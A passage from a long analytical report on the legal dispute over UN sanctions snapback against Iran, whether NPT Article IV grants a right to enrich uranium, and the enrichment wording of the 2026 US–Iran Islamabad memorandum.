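| Standing | Had announced in 2018 that it was leaving the deal | Never left, but Iran and Russia accuse them of breaches |
| The deal's dispute procedure | Not used | Opened in 2020, according to the E3; bypassed, according to Iran |
| Council members against | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15, with 2 abstaining |
| UN Secretariat | Left the sanctions machinery closed | Restored the committee's website and the sanctions list |

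In his letter, Araghchi treats the two cases as alike and claims that the Council "confirmed" in 2020 that the United States lacked standing. Individual members had said so in letters, but the Council itself had not confirmed it. If the views of most members were enough to settle the matter in 2020, then by the same standard they count against Iran in 2025.

Overall, the E3 have the stronger case. They had stayed in the deal, their complaint met the stated standard, and the draft resolution to continue the terminations failed. Their case is weakest on the missing first stage, where a neutral tribunal, if one existed, might well have asked them for more.

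Iran also cites the Non-Aligned Movement, whose 121 members called in October 2025 for the provisions of Resolution 2231 to end "in accordance with paragraph 8". This supports Iran's position less than it seems to, because paragraph 8 is subject to the snapback exception in paragraph 9, so a government that accepts the E3's complaint could endorse the same wording.

### The duty to suspend, as each side now describes it

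If the complaint was valid, the old provisions returned at the end of September 2025 and the expiry clause never took effect. Otherwise, the clause took effect on schedule three weeks later. The two sides therefore agree about most of the history but disagree about whether the old provisions returned.

| Period | E3, United States and most Council members | Russia and China | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
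| July 2006 to January 2016 | Duty to suspend in force | In force | Unlawful from the start |
| January 2016 to September 2025 | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| From the end of September 2025 | In force again | Still ended | Still ended |
| Since 18 October 2025 | In force, with no end date | Ended permanently; the Council has closed the file | Ended permanently; only the NPT and safeguards bind Iran |

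Russia and China cannot adopt the whole Iranian position, because they voted for the suspension demands. They claim instead that the duty to suspend was valid but ended. Iran goes further and draws on the deal's promise of equal treatment. Its foreign ministry declared on 18 October 2025 that the world must now treat its programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. In the 2015 text, however, that promise depended on successful implementation of the deal, and hardly anyone would say that the deal was successfully implemented over the following decade.

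Britain holds that Resolution 2231 "remains in force" alongside the six older resolutions. Paragraph 12 of that resolution ends only paragraphs 7, 8 and 16 to 20, so paragraph 1, which endorses the deal, survives. The E3's position therefore implies that the Council still urges full implementation of an agreement that includes Iranian enrichment, while requiring Iran to stop enriching. The same contradiction existed in late 2015, but then everyone expected it to end within months.

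On the E3's reading, snapback also restored the reverse veto. The suspension demands again have no expiry date, because snapback removed the one that Resolution 2231 had supplied. The Council could end them only by adopting a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could each veto. Fulfilling the promise in the US–Iran memorandum of June 2026 to end the Council's resolutions therefore depends on Britain and France as well as the United States. On the Russian and Chinese reading, those resolutions have already ended.

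### A committee without a chair

The Secretariat acted on the E3's reading. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, and it has put back online the website of the 1737 sanctions committee and the list of sanctioned people and companies. Resolution 1737 created the committee in 2006.

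Araghchi replied that the Secretariat is an administrative body with no power to interpret resolutions. Russia's foreign ministry went further, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and accused the Secretariat of breaching Article 100 of the Charter, which protects its independence from governments. Officials cannot decide a legal dispute between Council members, but under paragraph 12 the provisions return without any further decision, so the officials had to choose one version of the website or the other, and leaving the old one up would have favoured Russia. Russia's stronger point is about consistency, since in 2020 Guterres had treated a dispute over the notice as a reason to do nothing.

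The outcome of each dispute in the Security Council in 2026 depended on the voting rule, because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. When the United States, as president for March, called a meeting on the committee's work, Russia demanded a vote on the agenda and lost eleven to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The same thing happened in June, with the same count. Pakistan had voted on Iran's side the previous September, so its abstentions suggest that even a sympathetic member had become less willing to claim there was nothing to discuss.

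China and Russia have had much more success wherever the Council or the committee needs their consent. The committee adopts its reports by consensus, which let them block the one the United States had drafted for March. Security Council Report notes that in April they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. They also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to investigate violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The committee still had no chair in September, and the dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for its other subsidiary bodies that year.

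The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. The panel had formally existed for a year without any members. On 17 September the United States put a one-year extension to a vote. Eleven members supported it and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, which they could do because the matter was substantive rather than procedural.

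Russia and China can block the committee without confirming that it exists, though Washington and its European allies argue that blocking it does confirm this, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*. A government that considers a body illegitimate has good reason to vote against giving it staff, and the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, gave that reason, according to Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. The veto decided nothing about the sanctions themselves. Britain's ambassador said after the vote that they remained "fully in force" and bound every member state.

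Each member state follows its own reading. According to VOA, an American ambassador accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, contrary to Resolution 1929, and of buying Iranian missiles, contrary to Resolution 1747. If Russia did supply the helicopters, it violated a binding arms embargo under the American reading but made a lawful sale under its own. In June, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat run a reporting system until the members settled their differences, which would at least have given the Council some information.

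Most of these arguments concern arms, money and the committee, and enrichment comes up mainly through the IAEA. On 9 September 2026 the agency's Board of Governors voted to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that at a Council meeting the next day Nebenzya said Russia would not allow the reimposition of sanctions "under any circumstances". Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the Council that Iran was obliged to implement the resolutions "without exception", which on the British reading includes the demand to suspend enrichment. She also said that inspectors had had no access to Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025, so the United Nations could not verify whether Iran was enriching uranium.

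## Whether the texts recognised a right in law

The dispute over the Security Council's orders rests on an older one about what Iran was entitled to do before the Council issued any. Governments and lawyers hold three main views of Article IV of the NPT, and each leads to a different account of the 2013 and 2015 deals.

- Iran, many non-aligned states and the American law professor Daniel Joyner hold that Article IV already covers enrichment. If so, the deals had nothing to recognise, and Iran lost nothing when the drafters left the right out.
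- The United States holds that the treaty is silent on enrichment, and that the deals tolerated an Iranian programme without confirming a right to it.
- Pierre Goldschmidt (2013), in *Iran Should Ratify Additional Protocol*, holds that a state has the right for as long as it complies with the treaty and its inspection agreement. Goldschmidt, who used to run the IAEA's safeguards department, thought Iran had lost the treaty's guarantee by failing to comply.

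A "right" to enrich can mean that no rule forbids a state to enrich, or that other states are also obliged not to stop it. There is good evidence that the NPT leaves its members free to enrich under inspection, and much weaker evidence that it obliges other states not to stop them.

### The words of Article IV

Lawyers interpret treaties by the rules in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the convention, but the International Court of Justice has applied its rules as customary law in a case between them. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter then considers later agreements among the parties and later practice that shows a shared understanding. Last, the interpreter may use the drafting history to confirm the result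 or settle a meaning that is still unclear.

Article IV refers to "research, production and use of nuclear energy". Christopher Ford, the former American official who criticised the Joint Plan's wording, suggests in the Hudson Institute's *Misinterpreting the NPT* that the phrase refers to producing energy, not fuel. On his reading, a state may have a right to study, generate and consume nuclear energy without having a right to make fissile material. He puts this cautiously, saying it does not seem "so unreasonable".

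The reading is possible, but the treaty's silence supports it less than Ford suggests. Article IV doesn't mention reactors either, and nobody doubts that a member may build one. Ford could answer that a country needs a reactor to produce nuclear power but can buy the fuel abroad. The silence therefore leaves both readings open. Pandey (2026) similarly concludes in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* that the article neither specifically recognises a right to enrich nor explicitly prohibits enrichment.

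Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that states without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium. It requires inspectors to follow fissionable material in those states whether it is being "produced, processed or used", and the IAEA's statute includes enriched uranium in that material. There would be little point in arranging to inspect its production if these states were forbidden to produce it.

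The treaty's purpose favours the narrower reading. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, argue that inspectors cannot detect a diversion of material early enough to prevent a bomb. They cite the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which reached the same conclusion about enrichment and plutonium separation. If they are right, a treaty against the spread of weapons would defeat its purpose by guaranteeing every member a right to a fuel plant. But an interpreter uses purpose to choose between possible meanings, not to add a prohibition, and the drafters chose, perhaps unwisely, to rely on inspection as the safeguard.

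### What the drafters said in 1967 and 1968

*The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) reports that, during negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States told other governments that the treaty would not prohibit enriching uranium or stockpiling it, provided that both were under IAEA safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same in the 1968 ratification hearings. Goodman, who spent 30 years at the State Department, considers these statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the text together and jointly decided how to answer proposed amendments.

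The wording "not prohibited" is the best evidence against the view that the NPT bans safeguarded enrichment. It supports the Iranian view less strongly, because it describes a freedom, and an official can accept that no rule forbids an activity while denying that other states must tolerate it.

Both sides also cite failed amendments. Sokolski and Squassoni report that some countries wanted the treaty to recognise a right to the entire fuel cycle but did not succeed. Ford mentions a Mexican proposal for a right to use nuclear energy "in any manner", which the drafters also rejected. He adds that Burma's representative said giving up nuclear weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissionable material.

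An amendment can fail because the drafters reject the idea or because they think the text already contains it. Mohamed Shaker (2016), an Egyptian diplomat whose history of the negotiations first appeared in 1980, describes a case of the second kind. Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality" before "without discrimination" in Article IV, and apparently dropped the proposal after Canada's representative said the two phrases meant the same thing. Without similar evidence about the fuel-cycle amendments, their failure shows only that no one got explicit wording into the treaty.

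Shaker also describes a failed amendment that helps Iran's case. Brazil tried twice to give states without nuclear weapons a right to nuclear explosives for civil uses such as excavation. The drafters refused, and Article II expressly bans all nuclear explosive devices, peaceful or not. They thus prohibited one peaceful technology that was too close to a bomb, but did not prohibit enrichment. Sokolski and Squassoni reply that diplomats from Britain, Sweden and several developing countries raised the danger of fuel-making, and that others assured them the matter would be covered later. It never was, so this history explains why the treaty has no ban on fuel-making but cannot substitute for one.

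A paragraph in the General Assembly resolution that commended the treaty in June 1968 comes closest in the record to linking the right with enrichment. According to Shaker, the sponsors added it to satisfy Italy and other countries worried about their supplies. It provides that all signatories have the right to engage in "research, production and use of nuclear energy", and that they "will be able to acquire" fissionable materials and equipment for "the processing, use and production of nuclear material". An Iranian lawyer can fairly argue that equipment for producing nuclear material includes centrifuges. But the paragraph uses the word "right" only for nuclear energy, not for acquiring equipment. The Joint Plan separated the right from enrichment in almost the same way 45 years later.

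### Whether other states must respect the right

Joyner's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (Arms Control Law, 2013) makes the fullest argument that Iran has a claim, in four steps.

1. Under the *Lotus* principle, named after a judgment of 1927, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. No general rule prohibits peaceful enrichment.
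2. More than 190 states have acknowledged in Article IV an inalienable right to nuclear energy, which Joyner reads as covering the whole fuel cycle. This suggests to him that it is one of the fundamental rights of states.
3. Fundamental rights bind other states and international organisations with the force of *jus cogens*, the small class of rules that no treaty can override.
4. Resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, broke this duty and therefore had no legal effect.

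Ford, who disagrees with almost everything else in Joyner's book on the NPT, calls the *Lotus* point its strongest part. But that point establishes only a freedom, and the claim depends on the next two steps, which have much less support. Courts and governments usually reserve *jus cogens* for prohibitions such as those on genocide, slavery and torture. If the right to enrich belonged in that class, it would also be odd for states to bargain it away, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009. Joyner could answer that a state that consents to a limit suffers no wrong, but the right would then be an ordinary one that its holder can trade.

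Article IV is a poor basis for a claim. Its first paragraph provides that "nothing in this Treaty" shall affect the right, so it protects the right only against the NPT, not against the UN Charter or another government's sanctions. The second paragraph does impose a duty, since all parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange of equipment, materials and information. Nigeria had pressed for those words. According to Shaker, its representative argued that a right to take part in exchanges meant little unless other states were obliged to take part too. The drafters therefore understood the difference between a freedom and a claim, and they wrote a duty on others where they wanted one. Even then, Goodman reports, the United States made clear that the undertaking would not override its export controls or compel anyone to supply a particular technology.

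Joyner also answers Amy Reed's argument that the Security Council's demand prevailed over the NPT under Article 103 of the Charter. He points out that Article 103 ranks a member's Charter obligations above its other obligations and does not mention rights. He reads the words correctly, but this does not help Iran, because Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, and a state that was merely free to enrich can obey an order to stop without breaking any other obligation. A reader of Joyner's article raised the *Lockerbie* case as a further difficulty. Libya claimed a treaty right to try two bombing suspects itself, and in 1992 the International Court of Justice declined to protect that right for the time being because the Council had ordered Libya to hand them over. The ruling was provisional, but the Court applied Article 103 to a dispute in which a state was asserting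 rights.

### Whether the right depends on compliance

Goldschmidt, who said he was not a lawyer, told his Iranian interviewer that a state in full compliance has the right to enrich uranium, and that neither the NPT nor the IAEA's agreements limit the enrichment level. But he said Iran's right would not be guaranteed again until the IAEA's Board of Governors concluded that Iran had declared all its nuclear material and activities and that they were exclusively peaceful.

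Ford calls Article IV's condition that members act "in conformity with Articles I and II" a waiver of part of the freedom states would otherwise have had. *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, concludes that if a state engages in weapons-related work, "the right no longer holds".

Article IV's "in conformity" condition can apply either to an activity or to a state. If it applies to the activity, the treaty does not protect enrichment for a bomb, but a state with a bad record may still enrich for fuel. If it applies to the state, a state that commits one breach loses the whole right until somebody restores it. The grammar favours the first reading, because "in conformity" describes how a state develops nuclear energy. Article IV also does not provide for forfeiture, or specify who would decide on it or how a state would regain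 the right. Goldschmidt's test, clearance by the IAEA Board, is sensible policy but does not appear in the treaty.

A second gap is that Article IV does not mention Article III, which covers safeguards. The Board's finding against Iran, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) dates to 24 September 2005, was about safeguards. The United States also concluded that the undeclared programme was intended to produce weapons, which would breach Article II, but that was one government's judgement. To address this gap, supporters of the conditional view cite the final document of the 2000 NPT review conference. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *The right to dual-use technologies* (2018) notes that this document extended the condition to Article III.

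Review conferences have also helped Iran's case. In 1975 the members reaffirmed the inalienable right and noted with satisfaction that nothing in the treaty had been found to affect it. The 2010 final document calls for respect for each country's nuclear energy choices and fuel-cycle policies. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium acknowledges that such language would seem to presuppose a right to enrichment and reprocessing.

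The weight of these documents depends on whether the delegates meant to interpret the treaty, and Ford doubts that they ever did. He thinks delegations would stop agreeing on such texts if they expected them to count as binding later. He was writing about disarmament pledges, but his argument applies equally to the sentence about Article III and the sentence about fuel-cycle policies, so it weakens both the conditional view and the Iranian one.

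Goodman's version of the conditional view is the most convincing because it does not rely on forfeiture. He argues that safeguarded activities are presumed peaceful, and that a state loses this presumption if it hides material or facilities. Whether its enrichment is lawful then depends on Articles I, II and III, whatever Article IV provides. This explains why Iran's record mattered, without requiring anyone to decide whether its right had lapsed.

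The 2015 deal does not follow Goldschmidt's rule. It allowed Iran to run 5,060 centrifuges from January 2016, before the IAEA had reached the "Broader Conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities. Under the deal, reaching that conclusion would only bring forward the end of some remaining sanctions, otherwise due eight years after Adoption Day. If Goldschmidt is right about the law, Iran had not regained a right to enrich by 2016 and was enriching because the six powers had agreed to it.

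### Whether the deals interpreted Article IV

Iran could concede that the NPT was unclear in 1968 and argue that the six powers clarified it by accepting enrichment in 2013 and 2015. The Vienna Convention lets interpreters consider any later agreement "between the parties regarding the interpretation of the treaty". The deals were political commitments, which the State Department told Congress in 2015 were neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, but that alone does not rule them out. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a later agreement on interpretation need not be binding, as long as the parties are aware of a common understanding and accept it.

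Two other requirements are harder to meet. "The parties" means all the members of the NPT, some 190 states, of which only seven negotiated in Geneva and Vienna. An understanding among seven could at most be secondary evidence of what the treaty means. The agreement must also be about interpretation, and the Commission excluded cases in which states merely set up a practical arrangement. A list of "voluntary measures" with centrifuge numbers and expiry dates looks very much like a practical arrangement. Its one direct reference to the right puts it "under the relevant articles" of the NPT, which leaves the question to be answered from the treaty itself.

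Iran had also sought written recognition of its right to enrich for years. Mousavian (2015), in *The Iran nuclear dilemma*, recalls that when he was one of Iran's negotiators in the 2000s, the team offered to cap enrichment at 5%, export its enriched uranium or turn it into fuel rods, and accept wider inspections. In exchange, it wanted Iran's right to enrich under the NPT recognised, but the United States objected. Iran may still have been confident of its right, since people often ask for written confirmation of what they believe they already own. But when negotiators ask for a clause, fail to get it and sign anyway, it is hard to argue that the agreement implies it.

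American denials, such as John Kerry's on the day of the Joint Plan, reinforce this conclusion. Conduct can show that states share a reading of a treaty, but not while one of them openly rejects that reading. The denials also make it difficult for Iran to argue estoppel, the rule that holds a state to a clear assurance on which another has relied. Washington's assurance was about an enrichment programme on agreed terms.

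American denials of a right do not undo what American officials told the Senate in 1968 or create a prohibition on enrichment. Washington had also been less consistent than Kerry implied. Sokolski, who thinks there is no right, calls it "the awkward bit" that senior officials under both George W. Bush and Obama publicly conceded one. The Arms Control Association notes that Hillary Clinton told a House committee in March 2011 that Iran should be able to enrich under safeguards once it had resolved international concerns. Iran kept asserting its right, so its acceptance of a 3.67% enrichment cap cannot have been a concession that it had none.

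The practice of other countries is better evidence than the deals. Argentina, Brazil, Germany and Japan, all in good standing with the NPT, have pursued enrichment or reprocessing, and other members have not treated this as a breach. Sokolski and Squassoni see a series of "hall-passes" that the United States issued to its friends, such as its permission for Japan to separate plutonium from American-origin fuel. But the United States controlled that permission because it had supplied the fuel, and a supplier's consent is weak evidence of what the NPT allows. The practice supports a freedom to enrich under safeguards, but it does not show that members agree on a duty to let one another do so.

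The recitals of Resolution 2231, which reuse the wording of four of the suspension resolutions, add almost no evidence on whether the Council recognised a right to enrich. Either the right in those recitals does not include enrichment, or it does and the Council believed it could order a state to stop exercising it. Both explanations fit all five texts. Under either one, the Council did not share Joyner's view that such an order is void. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* also affirms a "fundamental shift" in the Council's approach and a wish for a new relationship with Iran, but these are statements about policy and have no bearing on the meaning of Article IV.

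### The non-precedent clause and the Gulf states

The six powers and Iran stated in paragraph xi of the 2015 deal that its provisions were only for implementation between them and "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state", for principles of international law or for "the rights and obligations under the NPT". The Joint Plan had no such clause. In paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the Security Council adopted nearly the same words and introduced them with the binding verb "Decides".

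The clause protected both sides by, in effect, reserving their positions on the treaty without stating them. The United States could tell other governments that Iran's 5,060 centrifuges gave them no legal argument for having their own. Iran could tell the IAEA that its unusual inspections and caps were not a new standard for NPT members, or for Iran itself once they expired.

Neighbouring states could still want the same terms, even though a clause like this can prevent a legal inference. The United Arab Emirates had the best grounds for complaint, because it had pledged in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. American officials had promoted this pledge as a "gold standard". In October 2015 Ed Royce, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the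 UAE no longer felt bound by it. The embassy responded that the government had not formally changed its position. The UAE did not build an enrichment plant.

A minute attached to the Emirati agreement also gives the Emirates more practical protection than a theory about precedent. It entitles them to terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other state in the Middle East without nuclear weapons, and to consultations on amending the agreement if another such state gets better terms. But the minute covers only agreements on "peaceful nuclear cooperation". An American agreement that allowed enrichment in Saudi Arabia would count, but the 2015 deal with Iran probably did not, because its core was a set of limits in exchange for sanctions relief.

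Saudi Arabia has refused to copy the Emirati pledge. In March 2015, before the final deal, Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former head of Saudi intelligence, said his country would want whatever Iran obtained in the talks. In January 2025 the Saudi energy minister announced that the kingdom intended to enrich uranium and sell it. Three months later, according to Sokolski, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested that the United States might help. Sokolski wondered whether Washington's opposition to Iranian enrichment had been "a one-off". In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments declared they had completed negotiations on a nuclear cooperation agreement.

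None of this shows that the non-precedent clause failed in law. Prince Turki was demanding equal treatment with a rival, not interpreting Article IV, and a state that is free to enrich does not need a precedent. Saudi Arabia wants technology and political acceptance from the United States, which can grant or refuse both whatever the NPT means. In 2013 the United States feared that a recognised right would spread to other countries, but by 2025 the demand for enrichment had spread without any right being recognised.

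### Rights "gained under this resolution"

On 20 October 2025, two days after Iran considers Resolution 2231 to have expired, its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, made the new claim that enrichment was among "the rights gained under this resolution" and that these rights "continue to stand", according to Iran International's *Iran says UN Resolution 2231 has formally ended* (2025). In the same briefing he called the 2015 deal "a temporary and conditional understanding". Abbas Araghchi had written to the United Nations that every restriction on Iran's programme had lapsed.

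Taken literally, Baghaei's claim is the weakest that Iran has made on the subject. For twelve years its diplomats had argued that the right was inalienable and came from the NPT. If so, Iran could not have gained it in 2015. The resolution is also an unlikely source for the right, because the Council endorsed a deal that allowed enrichment within limits and decided that the deal set no precedent for rights under the NPT. Iran itself reads the expiry clause as having ended all the resolution's provisions on 18 October. Under the Vienna Convention, rights already created by carrying out a treaty survive its end, but Resolution 2231 is not a treaty, and the permission to run 5,060 centrifuges under inspection did not give Iran a permanent right to run as many as it chose.

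A more careful spokesman could have argued more persuasively that Iran recovered whatever freedom to enrich it had before 2006 when the Council terminated its suspension demands in January 2016. The deal restricted that freedom only temporarily, so the freedom remained when the restrictions ended. This argument does not need Resolution 2231 to grant a right, but it holds only if Iran is correct that the demands did not return in September 2025. If the E3 are correct that they did, Iran is again required to suspend enrichment, and its freedom under the NPT does not excuse it from complying.

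The NPT does not forbid a member to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards. In 2013 and 2015 the six powers accepted that Iran would do so within limits, but they did not acknowledge a duty to let it continue. The texts do not settle whether the "inalienable right" itself extends to enrichment, or whether a state that has broken its safeguards agreement keeps that right. The NPT has no clause referring disputes about its meaning to a court, so governments have had to deal with those questions themselves, and most have chosen to argue over them rather than resolve them.

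## Enrichment wording in the US–Iran talks of 2025 and 2026

The United States and Iran resumed talks on enrichment in spring 2025, with Oman mediating between Donald Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. The United States now wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether. In 2013 it had decided to accept an Iranian enrichment programme months before the Joint Plan, so the drafters only had to avoid calling enrichment a right.

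### The consortium idea of 2025

On 11 May 2025 Araghchi suggested to Witkoff that Iran enrich uranium in a joint consortium with Arab countries, with American involvement. Iran International reported this, citing a New York Times report based on four Iranian officials. In the same week Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Ali Khamenei, offered international supervision of Iran's enrichment in exchange for an immediate end to economic sanctions, and said Iran would sign such a deal that day. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Trump as saying that the Iranians were "not going to be making any nuclear dust".

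The first formal American proposal, which reached Iran through Oman on 31 May, also included a consortium. Israel National News' *US presents nuclear proposal to Iran as uranium stockpile surges*, citing another New York Times report, describes the proposal as a list of bullet points urging Iran to stop enriching and to join a regional nuclear power consortium with the United States, Saudi Arabia and other Arab states. Araghchi promised a reply in line with "the rights of the people of Iran".

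Both governments could have signed a sentence in favour of a regional consortium, but it would not have solved much, because Iran would go on enriching under Araghchi's version and stop under Witkoff's. Inspectors would have known within weeks which version Iran was following, and the other side would have called that a breach. In 2013, by contrast, both sides already expected Iran to run some centrifuges, and the wording left unresolved why it could do so.

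Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which ended the talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), the strikes also halted enrichment, but key materials and technology survived.

### From a ban to a suspension

When the two sides met in Geneva in late February 2026, Iran again asked for written recognition of its right to enrich. An Iranian official told Al Jazeera that Iran's proposal "affirms that uranium enrichment is a sovereign right" and offers a temporary freeze, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Rejects 'Zero Uranium Enrichment' in Latest Round of Nuclear Talks*. Iran would pause enrichment for several years, then resume it at a scale based on the fuel needs of certain planned research reactors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators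 Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. The Association had not seen the proposal and relied on officials who knew its contents. The Association also thought that Witkoff had misunderstood Iran's positions and had probably given Trump the impression that Iran was not negotiating seriously.

On 28 February 2026, two days after Iran made this proposal, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran struck back at targets that included Gulf states, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April and then mediated talks on a memorandum to end the war.

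In April the White House still called its opposition to enrichment in Iran a "red line" (Weiss, 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). But by May Trump was saying that "20 years is enough". American negotiators had reportedly proposed a 20-year suspension, while Iran had insisted on five, according to the Latin Times. On 14 June Trump suggested to The New York Times that he would accept 15 years, but Iran wanted a shorter period (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

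A 15-year suspension implies that Iran may enrich again afterwards, so Trump had conceded more than the length of a ban. Kelsey Davenport, who directs non-proliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, called the change "a pragmatic step" (Davenport (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*). It also made compromise easier, because negotiators can settle on a length between five and fifteen years. Yet the memorandum the two presidents signed on 17 June 2026 does not mention a suspension.

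### The memorandum beside the Joint Plan

Two versions of the Islamabad memorandum are in circulation. Semafor published a transcript of the text as a senior American official read it to reporters on 17 June, and News Central Asia's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) gives a written text credited to the American broadcaster NPR. They differ slightly. For example, the parties "agreed to discuss" enrichment in the read-out and "agree to discuss" it in the written version.

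| Matter | Joint Plan, 2013 | Islamabad memorandum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" | None on nuclear matters |
| Enrichment in the final deal | "Would involve a mutually defined enrichment programme" | The parties agree "to discuss the issue of enrichment" |
| NPT | The source of the right | Not mentioned |
| Needs | Limits "consistent with practical needs" | "Nuclear needs", with no link to limits |
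| Matters to be limited | Level, capacity, location, stocks, scope and period | None listed |
| Enrichment in the interim | Up to 5%, with no added centrifuges | "The current status quo" |
| Highly enriched stock | Half turned into oxide, half diluted | Method to be agreed; at minimum, dilution on site |
| Security Council resolutions | "Addressing" them before the final deal | The United States undertakes to "terminate" them |
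| Time for talks | Six months, renewable | 60 days, extendable |

In the memorandum, Iran gave up the Joint Plan's references to a right to nuclear energy and an enrichment programme, which left its negotiators with much less text to cite. The memorandum's promise to discuss enrichment allows for an outcome of no enrichment, which the Joint Plan's "would involve" ruled out.

Some of the wording in paragraph 8 helps Iran. The parties agree to discuss enrichment "and other mutually agreed matters" relating to Iran's "nuclear needs". The word "other" puts enrichment among the matters that relate to those needs, so an Iranian lawyer could argue that the United States had accepted that Iran needs it. An American could answer that putting a topic on an agenda is not a concession. The memorandum thus leaves room to argue about whether Iran needs any enrichment, while the argument under the Joint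 Plan could be about how much it needed.

The rest of the sentence is circular. The discussion is to be "based on a satisfactory framework being agreed upon in the final Deal", so the parties would base their talks on a framework that would not exist until they concluded the deal. The paragraph also provides that the final deal "will confirm the provisions of this paragraph", but the only provision on enrichment is that the parties would discuss it.

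Paragraph 8 is firmer about the uranium Iran had already enriched. The parties agreed that the "minimum methodology" would be to dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. In AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), American officials stressed that dilution was the least Iran would have to do. Davenport writes that Trump apparently still wanted the diluted material shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. The wording suits both sides because "minimum" leaves room for export and "on site" lets Iran argue that it has no duty to export anything.

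The paragraph sets no level for the dilution, however, and Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* notes that dilution would not necessarily reduce the stock to zero. It would increase the quantity of uranium. By simple arithmetic, mixing all 440.9 kg of Iran's 60% uranium with natural uranium until it reached 3.67% would produce nearly nine tonnes, more than 40 times what the 2015 deal let Iran keep. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran had the centrifuges to enrich it again. The value of dilution therefore depended on the enrichment question, which the same paragraph postponed.

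Under paragraph 9, Iran "will maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" until the final deal. In 2013, a freeze meant that centrifuges kept spinning under a cap. By June 2026, the strikes had already stopped enrichment, so the most natural reading is that Iran would not restart it. On that reading, the United States obtained a temporary halt without the word "suspend". Some in Iran read the paragraph differently. Turani (2026), in *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US*, reports that some in the Revolutionary Guards objected to a freeze on enrichment "levels", which sounds more like a cap than a halt.

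In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, James Acton (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment found a more practical gap, which was that the parties had not defined the status quo. Iran had been clearing up and securing its bombed sites, and Acton asked whether it could dig out buried enriched uranium in the name of safety. Washington would call that a violation. The parties also could not easily check the status quo, because Iran had kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since June 2025, and Iran could even argue that the inspectors' absence was part of it. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said a week after the signing that there was "no plan for access" and that the final agreement would settle inspections.

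Acton compared the promise to discuss enrichment with Iran's 2004 agreement with the E3 to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean that Iran would give up enrichment permanently. Iran disagreed, and the agreement collapsed within a year. From this and other cases, Acton concluded that vagueness is "a recipe for failure". That is too sweeping, because the 2015 deal, his model of precision, left the right to enrich as vague as it had been in 2013. His criticism applies much better to the memorandum's undefined status quo, which was supposed to govern Iran's conduct from the day of signing.

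### Ending resolutions that Iran considered expired

The United States commits in paragraph 7 to terminate "all types of sanctions" against Iran, "including the United Nations Security Council resolutions". Iran held that these resolutions had expired, and the United States that snapback had restored them. The wording seems to fit the American position, since an expired resolution would not need to be terminated.

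Iran could sign anyway because the paragraph commits only the United States. Iran does not state in it that the resolutions are binding on Iran, and the text does not give the resolutions' numbers or dates. An Iranian diplomat could say that the United States had promised to stop enforcing measures that no longer had legal force. That promise would have been useful to Iran, because governments and banks that followed the American reading were applying those measures regardless of Iran's view. Mohammad Javad Zarif had reasoned similarly in 2013 about recognition of Iran's right to enrich.

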